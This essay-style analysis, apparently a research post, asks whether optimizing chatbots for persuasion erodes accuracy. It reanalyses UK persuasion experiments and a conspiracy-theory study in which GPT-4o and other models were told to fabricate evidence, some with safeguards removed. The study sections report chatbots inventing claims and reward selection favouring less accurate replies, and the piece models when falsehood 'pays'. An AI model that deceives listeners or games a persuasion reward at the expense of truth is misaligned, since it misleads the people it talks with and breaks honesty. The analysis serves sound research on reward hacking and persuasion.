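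In Frankfurt's account, the bullshitter cares about the facts only as far as they affect his chances of getting away with what he says. A score based on attitude change also depends on the truth in a limited way, because listeners sometimes catch false claims.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose a true claim moves the participant by $s_T$ points. A false claim in its place moves her by $s_F$ points if she believes it. With probability $\pi$ she catches it, and her attitude then moves $c$ points in the opposite direction. (Here $\pi$ is a single probability and no longer the chatbot's distribution over replies.) On average, the false claim earns more than the true one when

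$$(1-\pi)s_F - \pi c > s_T.$$

To put numbers in, take $s_T$ = 0.30. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim went with about that many extra points of persuasion, although this was a correlation across prompts and may overstate or understate what a single claim does. Let $s_F$ be 0.36 and $c$ be 0.30, both of which are invented. If the participant catches 5% of false claims, a false claim is worth 0.327 points on average, more than the true one. If she catches 10%, it is worth 0.294, and the true claim wins. The break-even point is

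$$\pi^* = \frac{s_F - s_T}{s_F + c},$$

or about 9% with these numbers. If $s_F$ is no larger than $s_T$, the condition fails at every $\pi$.

The break-even point depends heavily on how the participant reacts when she catches a false claim. If she ignores only that claim, $c$ is zero, and the chatbot gains from making false claims as long as she catches fewer than about 17% of them. If she instead stops believing everything the chatbot has told her, including 24 other claims worth 0.30 points each, $c$ is 7.2, and the chatbot gains only if she catches fewer than about 0.8%.

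Step 3 of the Goodhart explanation, in which truth doesn't enter the score, is therefore only approximately right, because the score reflects truth to the extent that listeners recognize errors. Optimization favours false claims on topics where $\pi$ is low. Our participant would probably notice a false claim about the car park on her own street, but she has no easy way to check one about rents in a foreign city. Her vigilance may therefore partly move the errors to topics she can't easily check.

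The condition compares averages, but strong selection can favour false claims even when they are no more persuasive on average, as the example with more variable false drafts showed.

An alternative to direct selection is that models run out of true claims when optimization pushes them to make more. This is correlated selection, because the reward comes from the number of claims. Suppose the chatbot can make ten claims about the green belt with 95% accuracy, and any further claims are only 60% accurate. Its overall accuracy falls from 95% with ten claims to 74% with 25, even though it has lost no knowledge and its false claims are no more persuasive than its true ones. At 0.30 points per claim, the 15 extra claims add 4.5 points of persuasion. Fifteen extra true claims would have added just as much, so a chatbot with a good library on planning policy could have gained those points without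 becoming less accurate.

### Telling the explanations apart

The table lists what we should expect if only one of the three explanations is at work.

| Question | Direct selection | Correlated selection | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does best-of-n selection alone lower accuracy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does ordering the model to fabricate raise persuasion? | Yes | No, unless the order also adds claims or detail | No |
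| Does the link between falsehood and persuasion vanish once researchers hold the number of claims fixed? | No | Yes, if the number of claims is what earns reward | There is no such link among replies from one model |
| Does a penalty on falsehood cost persuasion? | Yes | Only if true claims of the rewarded kind are scarce | Little or none |
| Do resistant audiences draw more falsehood? | Yes, if they resist true claims more than false ones | Yes, if persuading them takes more claims or detail | Only if training changes the weights more |
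| Would training on an unrelated or random reward do the same harm? | No | No | Yes |

Best-of-n selection is the easiest way to test whether erosion is the only cause of lost accuracy, because it doesn't change the weights. A drop in accuracy would show that selection can lower accuracy without erosion, but not which kind of selection was responsible. It also wouldn't rule out erosion in an experiment that does change the weights.

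Ordering a model to fabricate is the closest equivalent to muffling the heart, but the order can change much more than the truth of the claims. The model might write clumsier sentences or choose implausible figures. It might also have been fabricating a good deal already, in which case the order adds little. And an ordered fabrication may be the first one the model comes up with, rather than one that optimization kept because it worked. So if the order doesn't make the model more persuasive, that is evidence against direct selection, but its strength depends on how closely the ordered fabrications resemble the selected ones.

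Holding the number of claims fixed is a statistical substitute for that experiment. Jeler describes two measures that biologists use for the same purpose in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*. A selection differential relates reproductive success to one trait and ignores the others, while a selection gradient holds the other traits fixed. The two can differ considerably. In a 2004 laboratory study of water boatmen, a kind of aquatic insect, males with large claw-like segments on their front legs had about the same mating success as other males. The large segments put them at a disadvantage when males competed, but these males also tended to have bigger bodies, which helped, and the two effects cancelled out.

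If false claims make a reply slightly less persuasive, but the detail that accompanies them makes it more persuasive, a simple comparison of true and false replies might show no difference. Comparing replies with the same amount of detail would show how much falsehood reduces persuasion.

Adjusting for the number of claims can also hide how inventing claims makes a chatbot more persuasive. Suppose the chatbot gets from 10 claims to 25 by inventing the other 15. Comparing only conversations with the same number of claims then removes the main way the inventions made it more persuasive. This still counts as correlated selection, because 15 more true claims would have worked too. But a developer can't use that alternative if the chatbot doesn't have 15 more true claims.

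For the same reason, a penalty on falsehood can reduce persuasion even if listeners never prefer a false claim to a comparable true one. It removes the invented claims, and the chatbot has nothing to replace them with. Researchers could test this by adding the penalty and giving the chatbot more facts. If scarcity was the problem, the extra facts should restore most of the lost persuasion. Under direct selection, they should help much less, unless some of them are as convincing as the inventions.

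Resistant audiences provide the weakest test, because it's hard to learn much from how often a model lies to them without knowing why they are resistant. A sceptic might move only half as far as our participant in response to any claim, true or false, but react just as badly when she catches an error. With $s_T$ = 0.15, $s_F$ = 0.18 and $c$ = 0.30, false claims persuade her more than true ones on average only if she catches fewer than about 6% of them, compared with 9% for our participant. Direct selection should then produce less falsehood. If the sceptic has instead heard the real evidence before and discounts it, while the invented evidence is new to her, we might have $s_T$ = 0.15 and $s_F$ = 0.30. The threshold then rises to 25%, and direct selection should produce more falsehood.

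The best test of erosion would be to repeat the training but replace the attitude score with random numbers, or with something irrelevant such as the number of commas. If accuracy fell just as much, the persuasion reward would have little to do with the fall. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of training move the model about equally far from its original behaviour. Random rewards may push the weights back and forth without moving them far, and a reward for commas might favour long lists of claims, which would reintroduce correlated selection. Persuasion researchers don't seem to have run this test yet.

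### Whether the name fits

For a campaign that only wants to change minds, attitude change is the goal, not a proxy. One could therefore object that Goodhart's law doesn't apply, and that the loss of accuracy is a side effect, like pollution from a factory that makes the goods its owner wanted.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes the objection precise by defining reward hacking as a case where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. If the campaign's true reward is attitude change and its proxy measures attitude change perfectly, no such pair exists. The campaign's reward model may still have errors, but they are errors about persuasion, so the objection succeeds for this campaign as far as accuracy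 is concerned.

However, the definition relates two reward functions without specifying whose goal the second one represents. Suppose a housing charity uses the same chatbot and wants to persuade people honestly, so it subtracts half a point for each false claim. Policy A moves people 9 points with one false claim per conversation, and policy B moves them 11 points with six. B scores higher on attitude change, but by the charity's measure A scores 8.5 and B scores 8. The same optimization is therefore reward hacking by the charity's standard and a side effect by the campaign's. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* calls it reward hacking, as the charity would, and attributes it to an underspecified objective.

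This reply works, but it is a bit too easy. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if a change of policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. They prove that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. But training may never make such a policy change.

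Leaving something out of a reward can be harmless when the choices are more limited. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms, which its owner values equally. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a higher reward never means a worse result for the owner. If it covers only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

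*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking more by the effect of optimization. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the chatbot's original behaviour, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this standard, attitude change isn't a proxy for accuracy alone unless the chatbot's more persuasive replies were also its more accurate ones to begin with.

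Honest persuasion can meet the standard more easily because attitude change is part of the goal. Suppose policy B, the optimized chatbot, produces 2 points more attitude change than policy A, the original, but makes five more false claims. The optimization counts as hacking only if the penalty for each false claim is more than 0.4 points. If the charity set the penalty at 0.2, it would have to call the less accurate chatbot an improvement.

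## Experiments that selected replies by measured attitude change

In one of the UK experiments, a reward model picked replies from two chatbots. Persuasive effect rose by 2.32 points and accuracy fell by 2.22. Because the reward model did not change the chatbots' weights, the loss of accuracy must have come from selecting replies, not from damage to the models. In the same experiments, however, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the chatbots more accurate, and reward-model selection had no clear effect on the accuracy of commercial models.

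### How the experiments fit together

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They had 76,977 participants, counting people again each time they returned. They checked 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations on 707 political positions.

The first experiment supplied the training data. Thirteen models argued for ten positions, and GPT-4o then held a second round of conversations on a much wider set. The second experiment tested uses of this data on two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model had four versions: one with reward-model selection, one with fine-tuning, one with both and one with neither. The fine-tuning was possible because Meta publishes the models' weights. OpenAI and xAI don't publish the weights of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, so those models got reward-model selection only,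 in the second experiment, the third or both.

In most conversations, the model also received one of eight randomly assigned strategy instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to social norms, or lead with facts and evidence. One of the eight was simply to be as persuasive as possible.

In the first experiment, the more persuasive models also tended to be more accurate. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points and got 40% of its claims right, while GPT-4o moved them by 8.4 points and got 85% right. Across all thirteen models, the published averages imply a correlation of about 0.93 between persuasive effect and accuracy. Among the models the researchers prepared in the same way, using ten times as much computation in the original training was associated with 1.8 more points of persuasion and 5 more points of accuracy.

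The reward model learned from these conversations, in which the more persuasive models were generally also the more accurate ones. Selecting replies by the reward model's scores still made the Llama models less accurate. A better-informed model can be both more persuasive and more accurate than other models, while the more persuasive of its own drafts are slightly less accurate. The main text says the reward model's 56,283 training conversations were with GPT-4o, but the first experiment recorded only about 32,000 persuasive conversations with that model. The supplement's description of them as the complete chat data from that experiment fits better.

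### What reward-model selection changed

The table gives the average effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Llama rows pool both model sizes, and each row averages over models with and without the other treatment.

| Models and method | Persuasive effect, in points | Claims per conversation | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reward-model selection | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | +1.15 (1.00 to 1.31) | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) |
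| Llama, fine-tuning | +0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) | +0.42 (0.26 to 0.58) | +4.89 (3.99 to 5.80) |
| Commercial, reward-model selection, second experiment | −0.08 (−1.05 to 0.88) | +0.11 (−0.35 to 0.58) | −1.20 (−3.19 to 0.79) |
| Commercial, reward-model selection, third experiment | +0.80 (0.33 to 1.26) | +0.32 (−0.01 to 0.65) | −0.30 (−1.08 to 0.47) |

The gain in persuasion is large for such a simple method. Selection raised the small Llama model's effect from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above the roughly 8.5 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o without selection. It raised the large Llama model's effect from 7.6 to 9.8 points. The loss of accuracy is much smaller, but chance is very unlikely to explain it, and it also appears (as a fall of 1.8 points) if we average the 0–100 ratings instead of counting claims above 50.

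### Extra claims explain little of the extra persuasion

The reward model favoured drafts with more claims, but this would account for only about 15% of the 2.32-point gain in persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the 1.15 extra claims predict a gain of about 0.35 points.

The figure of 0.30 may not apply here, though, because it comes from comparing the eight strategies, which differ in much more than the number of claims. In the third experiment, models that appealed to social norms made about 12 claims per conversation, while those with the plain instruction made about 4 and persuaded slightly better. A simple regression on the strategy averages also gives different slopes for the two experiments, about 0.38 points per claim in the second and 0.26 in the third, where the models made nearly twice as many claims.

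The reward model also selects replies to suit a particular conversation. If our participant is worried about meadows, one claim about the legal protection of meadows may be more persuasive than five about house prices. An extra claim in a reply selected this way could easily add more persuasive effect than one that a model includes because it was told to give evidence. But even the steeper slope of 0.38 accounts for only 0.44 points of the gain.

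Participants' ratings suggest that the chosen replies may have felt more informative without containing many more checkable facts, a difference the claim count would miss. Those who talked with a Llama model under reward-model selection agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", by 3.3 points out of 100. Across strategies, each point on that scale was associated with about 0.40 points of persuasion, which would account for 1.3 of the 2.32 points. However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they must have learned something.

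Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across their experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. These shares are larger than the 15% from this arithmetic, but both results can be right because they measure different things. Their estimate covers every difference between conditions, including the large ones between strategies and between models, while the 15% covers only the effect of choosing among drafts.

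### How accurate the extra claims were

Suppose the Llama models made 5 claims per conversation before selection, 77% of them accurate. The 77% is a rough average over the versions with and without fine-tuning. The 5 is less certain because it is the average across strategies for the whole second experiment, and the published tables don't seem to give a separate baseline for the Llama models.

| | Before selection | After selection | Change |
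|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5.00 | 6.15 | +1.15 |
| Accurate | 3.85 | 4.60 | +0.75 |
| Inaccurate | 1.15 | 1.55 | +0.40 |

On these numbers, about 65% of the added claims were accurate. The figure would be 67% with a baseline of 4 claims and 63% with a baseline of 6. The listener hears more true claims and more false ones than before.

The reward model selected whole replies, so it may have replaced sound claims with less reliable ones, whereas the estimate assumes that selection kept the first five claims unchanged and added others. The average accuracy also excludes conversations without claims, which made up about a quarter of the Llama models' conversations.

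Those missing conversations could account for most of the observed fall in accuracy. Suppose selection leads a model to make a single claim in 5% of all conversations, where it would otherwise have made none, and half of those claims are false. The share of conversations with claims rises from 75% to 80%, and average accuracy falls from 77% to 75.3%, even though none of the other conversations becomes less accurate. The model would still make more false claims, but only because it made factual claims where it had previously offered only opinions.

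The arithmetic is some evidence against direct selection for falsehood. An extra 0.40 false claims per conversation can't plausibly account for most of the added persuasion, because each would have to move people by about 5 points to explain what the number of claims doesn't. So falsehood probably wasn't the main reason the selected replies were persuasive, though this calculation misses the possibility that selection also replaced weak false claims with stronger ones. False claims could still have made replies slightly more persuasive in their own right, and a small effect would be enough to explain the 2.22-point fall in accuracy. The arm in which the researchers told a model to fabricate and their regression on inaccurate claims provide more direct evidence on that question.

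A simpler test would be to fact-check the rejected drafts and compare their accuracy with that of the messages participants saw. For each message shown, the Llama model had written at least 11 other drafts in reply to the same words. The comparison would therefore measure the covariance between score and accuracy directly, without interference from earlier choices that changed the conversation.

### Commercial models

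Reward-model selection had a much smaller effect on the commercial models. In the second experiment, it had no detectable effect on any outcome. In the third, where the reward model chose among 20 drafts instead of 12, selection added 0.80 points of persuasion, about a third of the gain for the Llama models.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from. This fits the formula for best-of-n selection, in which choosing the best draft adds little persuasiveness if the drafts are nearly equally persuasive, and loses little accuracy if they are also nearly equally accurate. The reward model's unfamiliarity with some of the commercial models doesn't look like the main problem. It had never seen conversations with GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or the newer GPT-4o, yet those three gained 1.3, 0.6 and 1.0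 points in the third experiment, while the older GPT-4o, which supplied much of the training data, gained only 0.3.

The accuracy results leave open whether selection makes the commercial models less accurate. Weighting the two experiments by their precision gives a change of −0.4 points, with an interval from about −1.2 to +0.3. The Llama models lost 0.96 points of accuracy for each point of persuasion they gained. At that rate, a gain of 0.80 points in persuasion would come with a loss of 0.77 points of accuracy, which is inside the third experiment's interval of −1.08 to +0.47. The commercial models may have lost no accuracy, or they may have lost it at the same rate as the Llama models but gained too little persuasion for the loss to be detectable.

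### Why fine-tuning raised accuracy

Fine-tuning looks like a counterexample to the Goodhart explanation. The researchers chose training conversations by how much people's attitudes had changed, without checking whether the claims were true, and the resulting models were 4.89 points more accurate.

GPT-4o wrote about 76% of the roughly 42,300 conversations from the first experiment that remained eligible after the researchers dropped the least persuasive models. Its accuracy in that experiment was 85%, compared with 74% for the large Llama model and 69% for the small one. Weighted by number of eligible conversations, the models' average accuracy was about 83%, some 11 points higher than the two Llama models would average in the proportions used in the second experiment. Fine-tuning trained the Llama models to imitate a more accurate source, and it closed nearly half of that gap.

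Selecting replies by attitude change probably contributed little to the loss of accuracy, because attitude change in a single conversation is a very noisy measure of persuasiveness. The standard errors in the second experiment imply that people's final attitudes varied by about 15 points around what their initial attitudes predicted.

To see how much this matters, suppose that conversations really do differ in persuasive quality, with a standard deviation of 2 points (a guess), and that everything else is noise. The top quarter of conversations then have outcomes about 1.27 × 15 = 19 points above prediction. Their true advantage in quality is only

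$$1.27 \times \frac{2^2}{15} \approx 0.34 \text{ points}.$$

Nearly all of the chosen conversations' apparent advantage is luck, which imitation can't reproduce. The observed gain of 0.26 points is about what such weak selection should produce, although this agreement depends on the guess. The reward model learned from similarly noisy outcomes and did much better. It could average over tens of thousands of conversations to find what tended to work, whereas fine-tuning copied each chosen conversation.

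In terms of the Price equation, the selection term was close to zero and the copying term was positive. The result shows that fine-tuning a model on persuasive conversations needn't reduce its accuracy, at least when the source of the conversations is more accurate than the model. It doesn't show that optimizing for persuasion improves accuracy, because the fine-tuning hardly optimized for persuasion. A useful comparison would have been to fine-tune the same Llama models on a random quarter of the eligible conversations. If accuracy rose by 5 points there too, the teacher would account for the whole gain.

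The comparison is also flawed because the models without fine-tuning received one of the eight strategy instructions at random, while the fine-tuned models received none. One in eight conversations with the models without fine-tuning therefore used the instruction to lead with facts and evidence, which lowered accuracy in the commercial models. If it lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 5 to 9 points, as it did for the older GPT-4o, its absence might explain one or two points of the gain in accuracy at most, though the other instructions may have mattered too. Fine-tuning may also have increased persuasion by slightly more than the measured 0.26 points, because in the second experiment the eight strategies were on average about half a point more persuasive than the plain instruction alone. The reward-model comparison doesn't have this problem, because the researchers used the same instructions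 with and without selection.

### What happens when models make many more claims

Selection added about one claim per conversation. Telling a model to lead with facts and evidence added far more, so its results show how accuracy changes under stronger pressure to supply information. The next table compares that instruction with the other seven in the third experiment. The last column uses the same rough method as before to estimate how many of the additional claims were accurate.

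| Model | Persuasive effect, other → evidence | Claims, other → evidence | Accuracy, other → evidence | Accuracy of the additional claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 83% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 54% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 28% |

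The models that added the most claims added the least accurate ones. This fits the suggestion that models run out of facts they reliably get right. No one trained the models on attitude change between the two columns, so this pattern doesn't depend on persuasion optimization. But it does show a persuasive feature that becomes less accurate as a model produces more of it, which correlated selection requires.

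Four models with different training are only weak evidence of a trend, though. As well as more information, the instruction called for "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of", which steers a model away from the familiar facts it has learned best and towards claims that are harder to check.

The table suggests that the 2.22-point fall may understate how much accuracy would drop under a less restricted selection process. The researchers fixed the strategy for each conversation before the reward model saw any drafts, so it could not choose an evidence-heavy reply over a story written under a different instruction. They point out that selecting across strategies would probably be more persuasive. It would probably also favour the evidence instruction, which was associated with the larger drops in accuracy.

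The two versions of GPT-4o differ in the same way. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive and 12.53 points less accurate than the August 2024 version. Averaged over the eight strategies, it made about 11.7 claims per conversation, compared with 3.9 for the older version. At 0.30 points each, the additional claims would account for 2.3 points, or two-thirds, of the difference in persuasion, a much larger share than under reward-model selection.

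We can't attribute this to optimizing for persuasion, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the training of the two versions differed. Many changes could have made the newer version more talkative and more willing to cite figures, whatever the training was meant to achieve. The comparison is still suggestive because it shows how large the trade-off can get between two releases of a commercial product.

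### Choosing the most persuasive settings

A campaign could also select at a higher level, by trying many combinations of model, strategy, personalization and reward-model selection and keeping those that changed attitudes most. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what this would achieve. Picking the combinations with the best results would have exaggerated their effect, since some would have done well by luck. They therefore trained a statistical model to predict attitude change from the settings, and made the prediction for each conversation using data that excluded it. They then looked at the actual results of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

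| | Average conversation | 500 with the highest predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Persuasive effect among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 0.9 false claims in an average conversation and 6.8 in one of the 500. True claims also rise, from 4.7 to 15.8. At 0.30 points per claim, the 16.9 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points of persuasion.

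This result comes closest to showing what a determined persuader would get, even without asking for false claims. It is weaker evidence about mechanism than the reward-model result, because the 500 conversations differ from the average one in several ways at once. A campaign that picked the settings by hand would get whichever models happened to be persuasive, along with any other changes their developers had made to them.

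### How far to trust the fact-checking

These experiments used versions of GPT-4o as persuader, reward model and fact-checker. If GPT-4o is wrong about the green belt, for example, the fact-checker may make the same mistake as the persuader and rate a false claim as accurate. Web search should catch many of these errors, but probably not all.

Such shared errors would raise the measured accuracy of GPT-4o and of a Llama model that had learned to imitate it. Some of the 4.89-point gain from fine-tuning could therefore be agreement with the fact-checker, not accuracy. The two professional fact-checkers can't settle this, since they looked only at messages from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The fall in accuracy under reward-model selection is harder to explain by shared errors. If a reward model built on GPT-4o prefers drafts that resemble GPT-4o's own writing, shared errors would tend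 to raise the measured accuracy of the selected drafts, and the true fall would be larger than 2.22 points.

Comparisons between experiments are even less reliable. Without reward-model selection, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 80% accurate in the second experiment and 89% in the third. GPT-4.5 went from 70% to 81%. Both experiments used the same 697 positions and the same eight strategies, and the differences are much too large to be chance. Perhaps the fact-checker's behaviour or search results changed over the weeks the researchers ran it, or the companies changed the models without renaming them.

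Whatever the reason, the same model's measured accuracy changed between experiments by four or five times as much as reward-model selection changed it. This doesn't undermine the 2.22-point fall, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots with or without selection in the same experiment, so a drifting fact-checker should affect both groups about equally. It does make comparisons between experiments unreliable. GPT-4.5 scored 70% in the second experiment and the newer GPT-4o scored 76% in the third, but when the researchers tested both models in the third, GPT-4.5 was more accurate by 5 points.

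## Experiments that varied truthfulness and measured persuasion

Researchers can test for direct selection by varying how truthful a chatbot is and measuring its persuasiveness. In a test on UK policy questions, telling a chatbot to make up evidence didn't make it more persuasive. But in a test on conspiracy theories, telling a chatbot to stick to the truth made it much less persuasive when it argued for a theory, though not when it argued against one.

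### A chatbot told to fabricate

For some conversations in their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to play "an unscrupulous canvasser" and to make up data and research findings whenever these would persuade better than the truth. About 1,840 people talked with this version, and a similar number talked with the same model when it was told to lead with facts and evidence.

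The version told to fabricate was 2.51 points less accurate (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 4.29). Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, with an interval from 1.74 points lower to 0.28 points higher (p = .157). Hackenburg and colleagues read this as some evidence that inaccurate claims are a byproduct of persuasion rather than a cause of it.

The comparison may have been slightly biased against the fabricating version. Judging by the sample sizes, the reward model selected the replies shown to about 420 people in the other group, nearly a quarter of it. The fabricating version's replies don't seem to have been selected this way. Selection made the large Llama model about 2.2 points more persuasive, so it could account for 0.5 points of the 0.73-point difference in persuasion. Without selection, that difference would be about −0.2 points, with the upper end of the interval near +0.8,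 and the difference in accuracy would be about 3 points.

Either way, the instruction changed accuracy very little. Assuming the model made ten claims per conversation, a 3-point fall means about one more false claim in every three conversations. With an upper limit of 0.8 points, each false claim could then have added up to about 2.7 points more persuasion than the true claim it replaced. This rules out the advantage of about 5 points per false claim needed to explain most of the reward model's gain. It doesn't rule out an advantage of 0.06 points, which was enough to favor false claims in the earlier example with invented numbers. That advantage would have raised persuasion by about 0.02 points here, too little to detect with a standard error of 0.51.

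It is unclear why the instruction had so little effect on accuracy. Llama may already have been getting many facts wrong when it tried to supply evidence. The instruction also called for fabrication only when it would persuade better than the truth, and Llama may seldom have judged that it would. The supplement labels the condition "Information + Deception", but it prints the deception instruction as a separate role, without the information prompt's advice to cite specific studies and focus on facts the listener hasn't heard. If the model received only the deception text, the loss of that advice could have offset some of the persuasiveness it gained by fabricating.

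### False claims with the number of claims held fixed

Hackenburg and colleagues also regressed average attitude change on the average number of claims and the average number of inaccurate claims, across all the combinations of model, instruction and other settings in their experiments. With the total number of claims held fixed, the coefficient on inaccurate claims is the difference in attitude change when one claim is inaccurate instead of accurate. Direct selection requires that coefficient to be positive.

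| UK experiment | Points per claim | Difference if the claim is inaccurate | Implied value of an inaccurate claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, thirteen models | 1.21 (1.00 to 1.43) | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) | −2.24 |
| First, second round with GPT-4o | 0.43 (0.00 to 0.87) | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) | 0.23 |
| Second | 0.49 (0.27 to 0.72) | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.41) | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) | 0.01 |

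The last column is the sum of the other two. All four differences are negative, and two are clearly below zero. Taken at face value, the third experiment's results mean that an accurate claim added 0.31 points and an inaccurate one added almost nothing, so a chatbot that had run out of true claims would gain very little by making up false ones.

That reading is too strong. The first row mostly reflects model size, because the smallest models were inaccurate and were also unpersuasive for many reasons besides their false claims. The third experiment has a similar problem. Under the evidence instruction, each extra claim came with only 0.13 extra points of persuasion for Grok-3, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4.5. Grok-3's extra claims may have added so little because most of them were false, or because listeners stop taking in new claims after the first twenty or so. The regression gives every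 claim the same value, and the settings with the most claims also had the most false ones, so it would attribute any such saturation to inaccuracy.

An optimizer also selects among drafts of the same reply, while the regression compares averages across different models and instructions. The regression is decent evidence against a large general advantage for false claims, but it doesn't show whether the invented survey of councils would have been more persuasive than the best true answer to our participant's objection about meadows.

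### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, changed accuracy by much more. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side.

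The experiments had no control group, so the results are changes in belief from before the conversation to after it. Earlier studies with this method found essentially no change in belief among people who talked with a chatbot about something else.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version further trained to remove its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table counts a claim as false if an automated fact-checker with web access rated it below 40 out of 100.

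| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | −12.1 (−14.1 to −10.1) | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | −12.9 (−15.0 to −10.8) | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | −11.0 (−13.3 to −8.7) | 5.9% | 4.0% |

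When GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief about as much as it lowered it, even though fact-checking rated 91% of the participants' theories false. One participant in the second experiment thought it 49% likely that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After a conversation full of fabricated evidence, he or she put it at 99%. (A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, brought it down to 10%.)

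In the first experiment, participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale) and said they learned more new information from them. The freedom to invent evidence may have contributed to both results, but people who already found a theory half plausible may simply have liked hearing that they could be right.

The instruction to be accurate cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before.

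### What the accuracy instruction changed

The chatbot wrote about 1,250 words per conversation with or without the instruction, and its substantive claims fell from 12.6 to 12.0, so the instruction didn't work by making it say less. These averages combine conversations for and against the theories.

The instruction did make the chatbot abandon its side more often. When assigned to promote the theory, standard GPT-4o tried to do so in 97% of conversations without the instruction and 85% with it. In many of the conversations where it didn't try, the chatbot started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average.

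The rest of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot did promote the theory but persuaded less. The published averages imply that these raised belief by about 7.8 points, compared with 11.9 for all the standard conversations. By this arithmetic, weaker persuasion explains about 4.1 of the 7.4 points lost. Non-compliance explains the other 3.3, somewhat less than half, although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to it.

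The 4.1-point difference is the best evidence so far for direct selection, because the chatbot made about as many claims as before and persuaded less when fewer of them were false. But the difference is large to attribute to false claims alone. The instruction removed only about two false claims per conversation, so each would have had to add about 2 points more than whatever replaced it, while an average claim for a conspiracy theory added about 1 point. The argument may have depended heavily on a few fabrications. However, the instruction also asked for logical accuracy, so it may have discouraged the chatbot from drawing misleading conclusions from true facts, which could weaken an argument without changing how many of its claims are false.

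Misleading arguments built from true facts can still persuade. In Costello and colleagues' standard experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, compared with 11.9 for all such conversations. With safeguards removed, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 10.7 points, compared with 13.6 overall. This suggests that falsehood and persuasion are only weakly linked among conversations under the same instruction, which is closer to the comparison an optimizer makes. Differences between topics may hide a stronger link, though, because some theories have more real evidence behind them, and a chatbot arguing for one of those can be both more accurate and more convincing.

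The comparison between the standard and accurate versions is also weaker because the researchers recruited participants for each experiment separately, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average. The third experiment also had no preregistration of its own, and the researchers label its results exploratory. The age difference probably doesn't explain the result, since debunking worked about equally well in all three experiments. Within the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to the two sides, and promoting was still weaker than debunking even in conversations where GPT-4o would have argued for either side, by 3.1 points (interval 0.1 to 6.1).

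In the fourth experiment, newer models with permission to invent evidence produced very different amounts of falsehood.

| Model | False claims when promoting | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, so its result provides little evidence about whether falsehood persuades. Among the other three models, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief most. This makes it unlikely that the share of false claims mainly determines how well a model promotes conspiracy theories, but the models differ in too many ways for it to show that falsehood reduces persuasion.

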